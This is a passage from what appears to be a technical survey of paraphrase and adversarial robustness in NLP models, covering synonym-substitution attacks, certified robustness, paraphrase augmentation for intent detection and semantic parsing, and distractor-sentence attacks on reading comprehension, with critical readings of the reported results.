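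Bouri and Saoud tested the method on IMDB with three attacks that use different sources of synonyms.

| Model and attack | Ordinary training | Interval bounds | ASCC | Growth bound matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, no attack | 89.7% | 81.7% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| CNN, PWWS | 0.6% | 75.9% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| CNN, genetic | 2.6% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| CNN, PSO | 1.4% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
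| LSTM, no attack | 89.1% | 77.6% | 84.3% | 89.6% |
| LSTM, PWWS | 0.2% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| LSTM, genetic | 1.6% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| LSTM, PSO | 0.3% | 67.6% | 75.5% | 84.3% |

The main improvement is that clean accuracy did not fall. Under PWWS and the genetic attack, the CNN was less than a point more accurate than with interval bounds. On Yahoo! Answers, a topic classification dataset, it was 11 to 13 points more accurate than with interval bounds under every attack. The method helped less with S4, a newer type of recurrent network, whose accuracy on IMDB was 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO.

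With BERT, accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, twice the benchmark's figure for FreeLB++. The two numbers are not comparable, because Bouri and Saoud ran TextFooler with its default settings on 500 reviews, without the benchmark's limits.

Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it is the LSTM's accuracy under PSO, and PWWS reduced the same model to 76.8%. They also compute the LSTM's matrix only for the last step in each reading direction. Earlier words affect that step through the hidden state, and the matrix does not limit how much the hidden state can change.

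*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a follow-up, also penalises the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. It reports 80.3% accuracy under PWWS for the CNN on IMDB, although clean accuracy was only 79.4%. The attacked figure can be higher because it counts only reviews that the model first classified correctly. Multiplying the two shows that the CNN classifies about 64% of all reviews correctly under attack, well below the 76.3% of the earlier method. For the LSTM, the same calculation gives 76%, about the same as before. The second-order penalty therefore seems not to have improved robust accuracy on IMDB, and it lowered the CNN's clean accuracy by nearly 11 points.

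### What a certificate covers

An interval certificate proves that a particular trained network will label a particular text correctly under every combination of substitutions from a given synonym list, including combinations that no attack has tried. A certified accuracy of 74.2% means that such a proof exists for 74.2% of the test reviews, and any new review needs its own proof. On SNLI, the proofs cover substitutions in only one of the two sentences.

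The guarantee covers only substitutions on the list, so the model may still change its answer when given a synonym that the list omits. If a listed word reverses the meaning, the model is guaranteed to keep an answer it should change.

The text must also keep the same number of words in the same order. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work in 2019, as did Bouri and colleagues in 2026. No certificate described here covers SCPN's reordering of "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", though it hardly changes the words. The certificates also wouldn't cover Gan and Ng's change from "happening to" to "going on with", which replaces two words with three.

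## Reworded user requests in intent detection and semantic parsing

People vary the length and word order of their requests to a voice assistant as freely as the vocabulary, so a fixed synonym list covers little of what they say. The assistant also has to predict more than one label for each request, which makes it harder to turn a paraphrase into a correct training example.

### Intents, slots and logical forms

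Given a request such as "Move my earliest alarm to 9am", many assistants of the period classified the sentence by intent, the task the user wanted done, in this case changing an alarm. They also tagged the words that filled slots, the details the task needed, such as "9am" for the time. The intent determined which program ran, and the slots supplied its inputs.

A semantic parser instead translates the whole request into a logical form, an expression that a computer can execute. For this request it might be

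set_time(argmin(alarms, time), 09:00),

where argmin selects the alarm with the earliest time. A logical form can nest one operation inside another, which a flat list of slots cannot do.

Suppose a paraphrase generator produces "Make it 9 in the morning for my first alarm". Researchers can copy the intent label from the original, but they have to find the slot again because the time now takes up four words in the middle of the sentence. The logical form stays the same only because the paraphrase is exact. If the generator had written "next alarm", the logical form would have to select a different alarm.

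The labels can also separate requests that most people would treat as paraphrases. "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" have different intents in a dataset that Facebook researchers used. Xu, Semnani and colleagues (2020), in *AutoQA*, give the example of "restaurants near me" and "restaurants close to my home". People can often use these interchangeably, but they need different logical forms.

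### Four test sets of reworded requests

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) studied requests about alarms and the weather, with 11 intents and 7 kinds of slot. The dataset had 25,000 requests for training and 7,000 for testing. The baseline was a bidirectional LSTM with one output layer for the intent and another for the slots. It got the intent and every slot right in 87.1% of requests.

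They reworded the test requests in four ways. Three used back-translation: through Czech with the public system Nematus, through Czech with Facebook's in-house system, and through Spanish with the in-house system. The fourth used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a sentence into a vector and rebuild it. Adding noise to the vector makes the network output a variation of the sentence.

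The four sets differ in style. Spanish back-translation often added an article or changed a verb to its "-ing" form, as in "pausing my current alarm". Czech back-translation varied the words more, as in "suspend my current alarm". The autoencoder's outputs were furthest from the originals. For example, it turned "are the roads icy" into "are the roads snowy".

Each method produced up to five rewrites per request. Checking them all by hand would have taken too long, so Einolghozati and colleagues sampled only from rewrites for which the baseline predicted a different intent than for the original. Two annotators labelled each sampled rewrite from scratch, and a third settled disagreements. They discarded meaningless or ambiguous rewrites.

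This selection explains why the baseline scored only 21% to 34% on the four sets. The scores do not measure how often a rewording causes an error, because the sets leave out every rewrite that did not change the predicted intent.

The relabelling also means that the sets do not measure paraphrase invariance alone. The baseline changed its predicted intent on every item, yet its answers to the reworded requests were entirely correct for 29% of items on average. In those cases, either the baseline had been wrong about the original, which Einolghozati and colleagues say was rare, or the rewording had changed the correct intent. A model that kept its original answer would therefore be wrong on perhaps a quarter of the items or more.

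### Training labels for the paraphrases

To augment the training data, Einolghozati and colleagues back-translated the requests with the in-house system and kept up to five paraphrases of each. They copied the intent label from the original request. For the slot labels they used self-training, tagging the paraphrases with the baseline model and training a new model on those tags.

Self-training needs no human annotators, but it repeats the baseline's mistakes, which are most likely on unfamiliar wording. Copying the original request's intent to its paraphrase also introduces errors when back-translation turns "cancel" into "pause". Einolghozati and colleagues therefore gave the loss on paraphrases a weight of only 0.1, although equal weighting lowered accuracy on ordinary development data by less than a point.

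### Logit pairing

Their second method was a consistency loss on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing, which they adapted from work on images, adds this term to the ordinary loss:

(λ/P) Σ [ L(I, I′) + Σₛ L(Sₛ, S′ₛ) ].

The outer sum runs over P pairs of sentences. Each pair is either a request and its back-translation or two back-translations of the same request. I and I′ are the intent logits for the two sentences, Sₛ and S′ₛ are the logits for slot s, and L is the mean squared difference. Einolghozati and colleagues set λ to 0.01. Despite its name, the method does not use an adversarial attack to choose the paraphrases.

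Matching logits is stricter than matching probabilities. With two possible intents, logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) give the same probabilities, about 0.88 and 0.12. The KL divergence between the outputs is therefore zero, but the mean squared difference between the logits is 9.

The intent part of the loss term needs no labels, but the slot part requires knowing which words to compare. Einolghozati and colleagues again used self-trained tags and matched slots with the same label from left to right. This can match the wrong slots when a paraphrase changes their order. If "Move my 7am alarm to 9am" became "Make it 9am instead of 7am", the loss would compare the 7am in one sentence with the 9am in the other, and vice versa.

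They also tried clean logit pairing, which trains the model to give similar logits to different requests from the training set, rather than to paraphrases. The paired requests have the same intent and the same kinds of slot, such as "Wake me at 7" and "Set an alarm for noon".

### How far the gains carried over

The table gives accuracy on the original test requests and on the four reworded sets. The ensemble combines five baseline models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

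| Training | Original requests | Czech, Nematus | Czech, in-house | Spanish, in-house | Autoencoder | Average of reworded sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.1% | 28.4% | 34.2% | 21.4% | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| Ensemble of baselines | 88.2% | 31.8% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Augmentation, Spanish | 86.8% | 36.0% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| Augmentation, Czech | 86.8% | 37.0% | 50.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 39.0% |
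| Augmentation, both languages | 86.4% | 37.1% | 47.4% | 40.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| Clean logit pairing | 84.9% | 26.5% | 21.3% | 21.1% | 32.3% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, Spanish | 84.7% | 36.4% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 31.7% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial pairing and augmentation, both languages | 83.6% | 41.4% | 48.5% | 42.5% | 32.6% | 41.3% |
| The same with clean pairing added | 82.9% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 42.5% | 38.7% | 40.7% |

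Augmentation with Spanish back-translations raised accuracy by 20.1 points on the Spanish set, 7.2 on Czech rewrites from the same translation system, 7.6 on those from Nematus and 4.7 on the autoencoder's. Spanish logit pairing without augmentation gained more on the Spanish set (23.9 points) and slightly more on the Nematus set (8.0), but it gained only 1.3 points on the in-house Czech set and lost 1.1 on the autoencoder set.

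Some of these gains may come from how the researchers chose the test items. They selected rewrites based on whether the baseline's prediction changed, so another model trained on the same data could score higher just by making different mistakes. The five-model ensemble is a useful control for this, though combining models can itself raise scores. The ensemble gained 2.6 points on the autoencoder set, more than half of the 4.7 points gained from Spanish augmentation. It gained nothing on the in-house Czech set, so the 7.2-point gain from augmentation there is better evidence of transfer.

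Training on back-translations through the test set's pivot language helped much more when they also came from the same translation system. On the test set made with the in-house Czech system, augmentation with in-house Czech back-translations scored more than nine points higher than augmentation with in-house Spanish ones. On the Nematus test set, which was also made by translating through Czech, the difference was only one point. Matching only the system brought no clear benefit, since Spanish augmentation gained slightly less on the in-house Czech set than on the Nematus set.

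Combining adversarial logit pairing with augmentation gave the best average on the reworded sets, one point above augmentation alone. Einolghozati and colleagues do not report the size of these sets, so the gain could be due to chance. On the original requests, the combination was 2.8 points less accurate than augmentation alone, or about 200 more errors in 7,000 requests. For an assistant in everyday use, augmentation alone looks like the better choice.

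Clean logit pairing made the model worse on every set. Einolghozati and colleagues suggest that it prevents the model from using weak but helpful cues. The comparison is not exact, because they trained this version for longer and at a lower learning rate than the baseline. Combining clean pairing with the other two methods, however, gave the best result on the autoencoder set and the lowest accuracy on the original requests.

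### Rephrasings that users made themselves

When an assistant misunderstands a request, people often say it again in other words. Amazon researchers used this habit to collect real paraphrases in a system called MARUPA, which Falke, Boese and colleagues (2020) present in *Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations*. In their example, the assistant fails on "we decided to listen to the weeknd's blinding lights" but succeeds on "play blinding lights by the weekend". MARUPA turns the failed request into a training example as follows:

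1. A BERT classifier looks for paraphrases among requests that a user made within a short time.
2. A second classifier checks that the assistant misinterpreted the earlier request and understood the later one.
3. The system copies the intent from the successful request to the failed one and projects the slot labels across.
4. It keeps the new example only if the same annotation turns up repeatedly and consistently across many interactions.

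To project the slot labels, MARUPA matches each word of the failed request with the most similarly spelled word in the successful one, or leaves it unmatched. "Weeknd" and "weekend" differ by one letter out of seven, a similarity of about 0.86, so "weeknd" gets the artist label. The system averages the similarities across the failed request and discards the pair if the average is too low.

These labels come from a phrasing that the assistant interpreted correctly, whereas self-training uses the model's own prediction for a phrasing it may misinterpret. But a method that compares spelling cannot match "9am" with "nine in the morning".

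The first step also needs a strict definition of a paraphrase, since "set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6" differ by one character but mean different things. Falke and colleagues count two requests as paraphrases only if they have the same intent, slots and slot values. They trained the classifier on deliberately similar non-paraphrases, such as "play blinding lights by the weekend" and "play blinding lights in the kitchen". Retraining the assistant on the mined examples improved its recognition of intents and slots.

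Leung and Tan (2022), in *Efficient Semi-supervised Consistency Training for Natural Language Understanding*, used about 2.3 million MARUPA pairs without their labels. They trained a small BERT model with a KL consistency loss on requests from Portuguese-speaking users. The model only had to choose the general domain of a request, such as music or shopping, and did not have to find any slots.

They compared users' rephrasings with back-translation through seven languages and with dropout. Running the same sentence through the network twice with different dropout gives two slightly different outputs, which the consistency loss pulls together. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy when the model had only 2,998 labelled requests, compared with a model trained on all 2.7 million.

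| Source of the second version | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No consistency loss | −98.96% |
| Users' rephrasings | −22.42% |
| Dropout | −12.25% |
| Back-translation | −9.14% |

The first row probably overstates the benefit of the consistency loss, because a classifier that loses 99% of its accuracy has hardly learned the task. With 2% of the labels, the ordinary model was 2.40% below the fully trained one, slightly better than the dropout version, which was 2.71% below. On requests that did not appear in the training data, the dropout version still did better, at 5.62% below against 14.73%. With 5% of the labels, the ordinary model was ahead on both measures.

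Real rephrasings helped least, perhaps because they come from conversations in which the assistant had failed and so contain unusual requests and speech recognition errors. The other two methods used general requests, which probably resembled the test data more closely. Leung and Tan did not try back-translation or dropout alone on the MARUPA requests, so their results do not separate the effect of the rewordings from that of the requests themselves.

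Their test measured accuracy on ordinary requests, not whether predictions stayed the same when requests were reworded. Dropout changes no words, yet it came within about three points of back-translation. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning from unlabelled text rather than from the paraphrases, as with the random word replacements that Lowell and colleagues tested.

### From canonical utterances to training data

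Semantic parsers need training examples that pair a request with a logical form, but few people can write logical forms. Paraphrasing offers a way around this. Rules that turn a logical form into one clumsy but understandable sentence, called a canonical utterance, are much easier to write than rules that translate every possible question into a logical form.

Berant and Liang (2014), in *Semantic Parsing via Paraphrasing*, used canonical utterances to answer questions from Freebase, a large database of general facts. For each question, their parser finds a name such as "Elvis Presley" and builds several hundred candidate logical forms around it. It generates canonical utterances for them, such as "What location is the place of birth of Elvis Presley?", and a paraphrase model scores how well each utterance matches the user's question. The parser then runs the logical form whose utterance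 matches best.

This parser answered 39.9% of the questions in WebQuestions correctly, compared with 35.7% for the previous best system. On a second dataset, Free917, it scored 68.5%. A simpler version that scored matches by the number of shared words lost 4 points on development questions from Free917 and 10 on those from WebQuestions. Berant and Liang think the drop was smaller on Free917 because the people who wrote its questions were looking at Freebase facts and so stayed close to Freebase's wording. The questions in WebQuestions came from Google's search suggestions.

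In *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, Wang, Berant and Liang (2015) used canonical utterances to create training data for a new subject. A developer supplies a short phrase for each property in the database, such as "publication date". A general grammar combines these phrases into canonical utterances, each paired with a logical form. Crowd workers then reword the utterances, and each reworded version keeps the original's logical form. For example, a worker might turn "article that has the largest publication date" into "what is the newest published article?"

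The workers only have to understand a sentence, so this is quick and cheap. The dataset, Overnight, had 12,602 examples in seven subject areas. An eighth, on recipes, took the researchers less than a day. Human paraphrases contain errors too, and a check of 20 examples per area found that 17% were inaccurate.

The parser answered 58.8% of held-out questions correctly on average. Accuracy fell to 56.9% without a general database of paraphrases, but to 36.8% when the parser instead lost what it had learned about wording from the crowd workers' examples. The general database was therefore a poor substitute for examples from the same subject.

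### Parsers trained on paraphrases and questions from real users

Overnight's test questions were paraphrases of canonical utterances. To see how the method handled other wording, Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to make up their own calendar questions. The grammar could express 95 of the 181 usable questions. The parser answered 46.3% of those 95 correctly, compared with 74.4% of the paraphrased calendar questions. If questions outside the grammar count as failures, its accuracy on all 181 was about 24%.

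The grammar could not express "What is the agenda of the meeting?" because it lacked the necessary functions, but wording was also a problem. For 84.2% of the 95 questions, the parser's shortlist included a logical form that gave the correct answer, but the parser often failed to rank that form first.

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect!*, separated these two sources of error. They repeated the Overnight procedure for two existing datasets, GeoQuery (US geography) and Scholar (academic publications), whose original questions were not written as paraphrases of canonical utterances. A worker reworded the canonical utterance "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" as "What river that traverses California has the largest length?", while the original dataset has "What is the longest river in California?". The worker's version is correct but keeps much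 of the grammar's odd phrasing.

Herzig and Berant isolated the effect of wording by keeping the logical forms of the original training questions and changing only how the questions were phrased. They generated canonical utterances from the logical forms and had 12 graduate students in language processing reword the utterances. All the parsers in the table used the same kind of network, and the researchers tested them on original questions.

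| Training questions | GeoQuery | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Students' paraphrases, original logical forms | 77.7% | 73.5% |
| Crowd workers' paraphrases, logical forms from the grammar | 61.9% | 40.8% |

Wording alone accounted for a loss of 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar, even though Herzig and Berant had told the students to move away from the given phrasing. With older word vectors that ignore context, the losses were 13.3 and 11.0 points, so better pretraining narrowed the gap but left much of it. Crowd workers would probably stay closer to the canonical wording than the students did, so the loss from wording may be larger in ordinary use.

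The rest of the gap arose mainly because the grammar's logical forms did not match the ones people need. Negation, as in "state with no rivers", appeared in more than half of the generated examples but in only 1% of the original ones. The generated examples also lacked the logical structure of about a quarter of the original GeoQuery questions and more than a third of those in Scholar. On GeoQuery, the parser scored 78.7% on questions whose structure appeared in its training data and 10.7% on the others.

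The usual test, on held-out questions from the same source as the training data, would not have revealed any of this. Every parser scored above 80% on that test, including the one that scored 40.8% on the original Scholar questions.

Herzig and Berant instead started with users' questions. A program finds the five canonical utterances that seem closest to a question, and a crowd worker picks the one with the same meaning. Because the worker doesn't write a paraphrase, the training data keeps the users' wording. This raised accuracy to 72.0% on GeoQuery and 69.2% on Scholar, and cost $155 instead of $515. However, it requires unlabelled questions, which a developer may not have before a system is in use.

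### Changing the question and the logical form together

More paraphrases cannot supply logical structures missing from the training data, because a paraphrase keeps the logical form of the original. Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, instead changed the question and its logical form together. If the data contains "what states border texas?", their method can replace "texas" with "ohio" in both.

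It can also insert a whole phrase. For example, "states border texas" describes a set of states, so it can replace "ohio" in "what is the highest mountain in ohio?". The result is ungrammatical, but its logical form is correct and may have a structure that is new to the parser. A third version joins two questions and their logical forms into one longer example.

The best combinations of these changes raised accuracy from 85.0% to 89.3% on GeoQuery and from 76.3% to 83.3% on ATIS, a set of questions about flights. On Overnight, average accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 77.5%. Jia and Liang suggest that Overnight has so few possible logical forms that a parser gains little from learning how to combine them.

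Swapping names also trains a parser to change its output when a detail changes, whereas paraphrase augmentation and consistency losses reward it only for keeping the output the same. An assistant needs both kinds of training because it must distinguish "set volume to 3" from "set volume to 6" while treating paraphrases of each request alike.

### Replacing crowd workers with a language model

Xu and colleagues' AutoQA follows the Overnight procedure without human workers. It uses BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on ParaBank 2, to reword computer-generated questions about restaurants, films and other subjects. BART also generates new ways to refer to each property in the database, such as "people with a Stanford degree" for "people who are alumni of Stanford".

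BART's paraphrases often change the meaning. For example, a request for the book "the dark forest" is easily confused with one for a book *in* the dark forest. So Xu and colleagues first trained a parser on the computer-generated questions alone, then kept a paraphrase only if the parser translated it into exactly the same logical form as the original. A parser is very unlikely to produce a complete logical form by chance, so a match is good evidence that the meaning is unchanged. The same test would be far weaker in sentiment analysis, where there are only two labels.

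They then trained a new parser on the accepted paraphrases, and could repeat the process with it. In their example, the first parser is trained on a clumsy computer-generated request for the Tom Hanks film with the most actors. It can then parse "I'm looking for Tom Hanks movies with the most actors in them". A parser trained on that sentence can parse "What is the Tom Hanks movie with the biggest cast?"

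The table shows average accuracy on development questions in six subject areas. A logical form had to match the correct one exactly.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written property phrases and paraphrases | 73.8% |
| AutoQA | 67.4% |
| AutoQA without paraphrased questions | 59.1% |
| AutoQA with unfiltered paraphrases | 49.3% |
| Computer-generated questions only | 40.2% |

For a semantic parser, preserving the label matters more than adding variety. Compared with using no paraphrases, unfiltered ones lowered the score by about ten points, while filtered ones raised it by about eight. The unfiltered set already excluded paraphrases with the wrong names or numbers, so subtler changes of meaning caused the drop.

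The filter does the opposite of adversarial training by keeping the paraphrases that the current parser gets right and discarding the rest, including correct ones in unfamiliar wording. Repeating the process can recover some of these, but only if each round of training enables the next parser to handle more of them.

On the test questions, AutoQA scored 62.9% and the system with human data scored 69.3%. AutoQA had about 60 times as many paraphrases, but BART sometimes missed common expressions. For example, it never produced "employee" or "employed by" from "works for". Crowd workers wrote the test questions without canonical utterances to reword, which makes this a better test than Overnight's. But they saw a list of the database's properties, so their wording may still be closer to the database's than actual users' wording would be.

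### Function calls in large language models

Large language models can also rewrite a user's question as a canonical utterance, which is the direction of paraphrasing that Berant and Liang proposed. A program can limit the model's output to sentences that the grammar allows, so every output has a logical form. The model then needs few or no paraphrased training examples because it has already learned from a lot of varied text.

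In many current assistants, the model writes the command itself. In function calling, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the model names a tool and supplies arguments in a format the developer specified, and another program runs the tool. The choice of tool corresponds to the intent, and the arguments correspond to the slots.

In tool calling, the wording of the tool descriptions can matter as well as the wording of the request, because the model reads the descriptions to choose a tool. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which small edits to these descriptions changed which tool a model preferred. The paper's own subject is tools whose interfaces change after deployment while their function stays the same. Its method aims to make the model robust to these changes during use, without further training.

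*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) proposes estimating a model's uncertainty about each function call, so that a system can refuse to execute the calls most likely to be wrong. This would not make the model's answers more consistent across rewordings, but it could stop some of the resulting errors from affecting the user's alarms or files.

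## Tests on rewordings and attacks not used in training

People who train an assistant or a classifier cannot list in advance all the ways its users will phrase things, so the improvement that matters to them is on rewordings not used in training. Most experiments have measured something closer to the improvement on rewordings that were included in training.

### Four test sets and a control

Suppose a developer trains a model on back-translations through Spanish, and its accuracy on new Spanish back-translations rises by 20 points. The model may have become better at handling rewording in general, but it may also have learned the habits of one translation system, or simply benefited from more training. To tell these apart, an experimenter who trains on rewrites from a source A would test the model on four sets:

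1. new rewrites from A
2. rewrites from a variant of A with some incidental feature changed, such as the pivot language
3. rewrites from an unrelated source, B
4. rewordings written by people

The experiment also needs a control, a second model that gets the same amount of extra training on the original data. The gain on a test set T is then s(T) − s₀(T), where s is the trained model's score and s₀ the control's. Some test sets leave more room for improvement than others, so it helps to compute the share of the gap that training closes:

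share closed = [s(T) − s₀(T)] / [s₀(clean) − s₀(T)].

A model that handles rewording in general should close a similar share of the gap on all four sets, while one that has learned only the patterns specific to A will close most of the gap on the first set and little on the others.

Few studies have all these parts. Einolghozati and colleagues tested on rewrites from several sources, but not on any written by people. In Ivgi and Berant's experiment, the unseen attacks drew on the same synonyms as the training attacks. The robot study by Li and colleagues had the right control, but a language model wrote both its training and held-out paraphrases.

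### Jia and Liang's distractor sentences

The best-known failure to transfer involves an attack that adds text instead of paraphrasing it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) kept SQuAD's questions unchanged and added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a strong model of the time correctly answered "John Elway". When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

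A paraphrase attack tests whether a model changes its answer when the meaning stays the same. This attack exploits the opposite fault, over-stability. The model treats a sentence about a different game as if it answered the question, because the two share many words. Jia and Liang considered paraphrasing but judged it too hard to do reliably by machine, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about paraphrase invariance, but it shows that a model can pass a test on the attack it trained on without becoming robust.

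Their main attack, AddSent, builds the extra sentence in four steps:

1. It changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and swapping names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list with one entry for each of 26 types.
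3. It combines the two into a statement, here "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers remove sentences that contradict the right answer.

This gives up to five sentences per question. The attack tries each on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In an analysis of four of them, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of failures. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but part of that drop comes from taking the worst of several attempts. With one randomly chosen sentence per passage, they scored 89.2.

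Jia and Liang then tried training on the attack. Crowdsourcing corrections for the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected sentences from step 3. They trained one copy of BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples, and a second copy on the original data alone.

The augmented model scored 70.4 F1 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for the copy trained without augmentation. Its F1 on ordinary questions was slightly lower, at 75.1 against 75.8. By this measure, augmentation closed 87% of the gap between the unaugmented copy's scores on ordinary questions and on AddSent.

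Jia and Liang also tested both copies on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the misleading sentence at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The copy trained on original data scored 34.3, so the variant was no harder than AddSent for a model trained on neither. The copy trained on augmented data scored 39.2, which closes only 12% of the gap. They concluded that it had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

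The augmented model trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison was not quite fair. The extra data could have inflated its gain on AddSent, but it should have helped on AddSentMod too, which makes the small gain there more striking.

Another of their attacks, AddAny, searches for a sequence of ten words, grammatical or not, that misleads a particular model. An ensemble of BiDAF models scored 46.4 on sequences built to fool a single BiDAF model, but only 2.7 when the attack ran against the ensemble itself. Reusing attacks built for another model therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, as Si and colleagues also found with synonyms.

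### Varying the position and the fake answers

If the model had learned to ignore the last sentence, training on distractors in other positions should prevent this. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested this with AddSentDiverse, a version of AddSent that inserts the distractor at a random position. AddSentDiverse also draws each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type, so the model can't identify the distractor by a particular name.

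The model was a stronger version of BiDAF, and altered examples made up 20% of its training data. The table shows F1 scores. AddSentPrepend puts the distractor sentence at the start of the passage, and AddSentRandom puts it at a random position.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
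| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The second row repeats Jia and Liang's result with a different model and separates the effects of the two shortcuts. Moving the distractor from the end to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the more important cue. When the distractor could appear anywhere, 77% of this model's remaining errors were answers taken from the distractor.

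AddSentDiverse lost less than three points on AddSent and gained 30 on AddSentMod. But its training data already contained distractors in every position and a huge range of fake answers, so AddSentMod was no longer unseen. The result shows that wider coverage works, but it doesn't show that the model can handle what the training did not cover.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing that. Wang and Bansal trained four models that differed only in where the distractor appeared.

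| Position in training | Distractor last in test | Distractor first in test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The model trained with distractors in the middle of the passage also did well when they were at the start or end, where it had not seen them in training. This may be because it could not learn to avoid distractors by their position. A model can ignore the last sentence and lose few correct answers, but it cannot ignore everything between the first and last sentences. It would therefore have had to compare sentences with the question. Transfer may depend less on how many variants the training includes than on whether they leave the model an easy cue, such as position.

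With diverse training, F1 was still 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions. AddSent relies partly on antonyms, which often have similar word vectors, so Wang and Bansal marked each word in the question or passage that had a WordNet synonym or antonym in the other. With diverse training, these marks raised F1 from 76.95 to 78.91 on AddSent and from 83.49 to 84.49 on ordinary questions. With ordinary training, they made little difference (F1 was 44.60 on AddSent), presumably because SQuAD has too few misleading sentences for a model to learn to use the marks.

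### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model that fails on reworded or altered inputs may be incapable of handling them, or it may never have seen anything like them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to find out. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, fine-tune it on a small number of examples from the harder test's own distribution, and measure it again on held-out examples of both kinds. They distinguish three outcomes:

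| Outcome | Harder test | Ordinary test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap closes | Score holds | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Little change | Score holds | The model itself has a weakness |
| 3 | Gap may close | Score falls | The two datasets conflict in some way |

They applied this to two models on each of five natural language inference tests. Two of the tests add a meaningless phrase to the second sentence of each pair, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, one model showed the first outcome, closing over 90% of the gap on both tests and staying accurate on ordinary data.

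Fine-tuning barely helped with misspelled words, even for a version of the model that also read words letter by letter. It also barely helped on a test that lengthened the first sentence by adding "and true is true" five times.

The third outcome appeared on a test of numerical reasoning, where training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model but substantially lowered its accuracy on ordinary data. That is too few examples to teach a model arithmetic, but the model didn't need arithmetic because the wording of the test items often predicted their labels. In 35% of items, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to score above 80%.

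AddSent also fell into the third group. Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered performance on ordinary SQuAD questions by about 7%. Liu and colleagues suspected the same shortcut that Jia and Liang did, because the distractor was always the last sentence.

Inoculation trains and tests on the same kind of alteration, so it cannot measure transfer to other kinds. The first outcome is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a model might close the gap by learning to handle irrelevant additions in general or only by learning to ignore the words "and true is true". Testing with a different meaningless phrase would show which it had learned. Similarly, a model trained and tested on paraphrases from a single generator might have learned to handle only that generator's paraphrases.

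In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) added such a test for distractors by shuffling the sentences of each passage. They fine-tuned a small transformer on examples from a version of AddSent with at most one distractor per passage. They chose the examples in one of three ways: at random, from those with distractors, or from the most ambiguous, meaning those on which the model's score varied most from one training pass to the next. The table shows F1 scores. TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions.

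| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | Distractor last | Sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

About half the gain remained when the passages were shuffled, a much larger share than in Jia and Liang's experiment. With random selection, the score on shuffled passages levelled off and then fell as the number of examples grew, which is consistent with the model relying increasingly on position. Choosing ambiguous examples worked better, though it lowered scores by nearly three points on both SQuAD and TriviaQA.

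These gains may be overstated. The test set had only 1,787 items, and Chen and Tanrikulu do not say that they excluded the fine-tuning examples from it. If they did not, the model had already trained on up to 39% of the test items. The shuffled set has the same questions and answers, so it would not correct for this.

### Perturbed embeddings and AddSent

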